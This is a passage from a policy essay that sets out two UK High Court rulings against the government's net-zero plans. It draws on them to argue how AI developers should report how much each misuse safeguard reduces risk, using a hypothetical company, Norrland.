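The report to Parliament had similar faults. The government argued that it only had to tell Parliament what its policies were. The judge disagreed, because the report was meant to let Parliament and the public assess whether the policies were likely to work. The report had to include the estimated effects of individual policies, disclose the 5 per cent shortfall and explain how the government expected to close it. According to the High Court's summary, the judge gave the government until the end of March 2023 to produce a new report.

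### What the court left to the minister

The judge rejected the campaigners' argument that the minister could approve a plan only if its quantified policies added up to 100 per cent of the cuts. Predictions that far ahead are uncertain and take judgement to calculate, so the minister could rely partly on policies whose effects nobody could yet measure. He didn't have to be certain that the plan would succeed, but the bigger the gap in the quantified savings, the stronger the case he would need that other policies could fill it.

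The government could treat policies as a group if they worked together and their effects were hard to separate. It could include early-stage proposals. It didn't have to publish its models or detailed workings, and officials had some discretion over how much to tell the minister about timing. The judge also limited the ruling to when the minister approved the strategy and reported to Parliament. He did not decide how often officials would have to repeat the calculations afterwards.

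Holgate did not accept uncertainty as a reason for leaving out the estimates. He quoted a 2020 Irish Supreme Court ruling, which held that the public was entitled to know a climate plan "with some reasonable degree of specificity". The Irish court had accepted that estimates for new technology could be heavily qualified and change later. Holgate was careful about the comparison because the Irish law required the government to "specify" how it would meet its target, and the British Act did not use that word. He relied instead on the need to explain and quantify the policies.

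### The second plan, and the second defeat

The government replaced the strategy with a Carbon Budget Delivery Plan in March 2023. Officials now gave the minister, Grant Shapps, a table of the policies and the risks to each. They told him that the quantified policies would deliver 97 per cent of the savings for the sixth carbon budget. The High Court's *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024) records that they also told him this figure relied on the government delivering the whole package, and that it was reasonable to expect this.

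An internal government briefing four months earlier had shown that officials had at least medium confidence in only just over half of the savings needed. The environment department had warned that its own figures generally represented "maximum feasible savings rather than a likely scenario". Officials had given each policy a colour rating for its chances of success, but the advice Shapps received in March described the risks in words and left the ratings out.

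The same three groups sued and won again, although the court allowed their challenges only in part, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of two of the barristers involved. Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan was unlawful* explains that Mr Justice Sheldon found the decision irrational because Shapps had assumed that every policy would be delivered in full, which the evidence didn't justify. If he had instead expected some to fall short, he had too little information to tell which ones. The government had 12 months to write a third plan, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court finds the UK's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Unlawful* (2024).

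The government had argued that the phrase about full delivery only described how officials had added up the numbers, and that some policies might do better than expected. The civil servant in charge told the court that quantifying and weighing the risk of every policy would be extraordinarily complex and require a great deal of extra work. AI developers make much the same objection to detailed reports. According to Linklaters, though, the more basic problem was that the minister couldn't tell which policies might fall short. Officials had already rated the policies, so they could probably have told him without modelling every risk statistically.

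### How far the comparison holds for AI

The parallel is strongest for the person who approves a release. Norrland's chief executive might read that "Fjord 3's safeguards reduce the risk of biological misuse to an acceptable level". That claim could rest on the filter, identity checks, account monitoring and the vetting of laboratories. If the filter provides nearly all the protection, the executive ought to know that, and how likely the filter is to fail. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, so assuming that every measure will work in full is as doubtful in AI as it was in the climate plans.

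The rulings also suggest a reasonable limit on the paperwork. Norrland could assess measures together when they depend on each other, include safeguards whose effect it can't yet measure, and keep its detailed workings private, but it would have to disclose how much of its argument rests on judgement. The American plan would fail even this modest test because it contains no estimate of how much any of its actions would reduce the risk from AI.

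However, the court asked for detail about each policy, and the government didn't have to describe what it would do about each source of emissions, such as every power station. A close equivalent for AI would be a framework that explained what each type of safeguard contributes across a company's models, rather than listing the safeguards for each model. The climate cases therefore give only weak support for requiring a separate report on every release.

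The comparison with climate law is weakest on targets. Holgate could ask what would fill a gap of 5 per cent because Parliament had approved a limit of 965 million tonnes for those five years. The 2024 ruling had the same basis. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government's climate change plan found to be unlawful for the second time* (2024) points out that ministers have a legal duty to be satisfied that their policies will meet the targets. The American plan isn't binding and sets no maximum level of AI risk. California's law doesn't set one either, and the EU Code lets each company choose its own criteria. A court could hold Norrland to a blocking rate of 95 per cent if the law made that promise binding, but it couldn't use the climate cases to decide whether 95 per cent was enough.

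Emissions also add up in a way that AI risks don't. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a car or a factory, so Britain can miss its goal for transport and make up the difference with cleaner electricity. Norrland can't make up for a weak filter on Fjord 3 Mini with an excellent one on Fjord 3, because an attacker will use Mini. A national total therefore measures climate progress well, but an average across a company's models could hide the model with the weakest safeguards.
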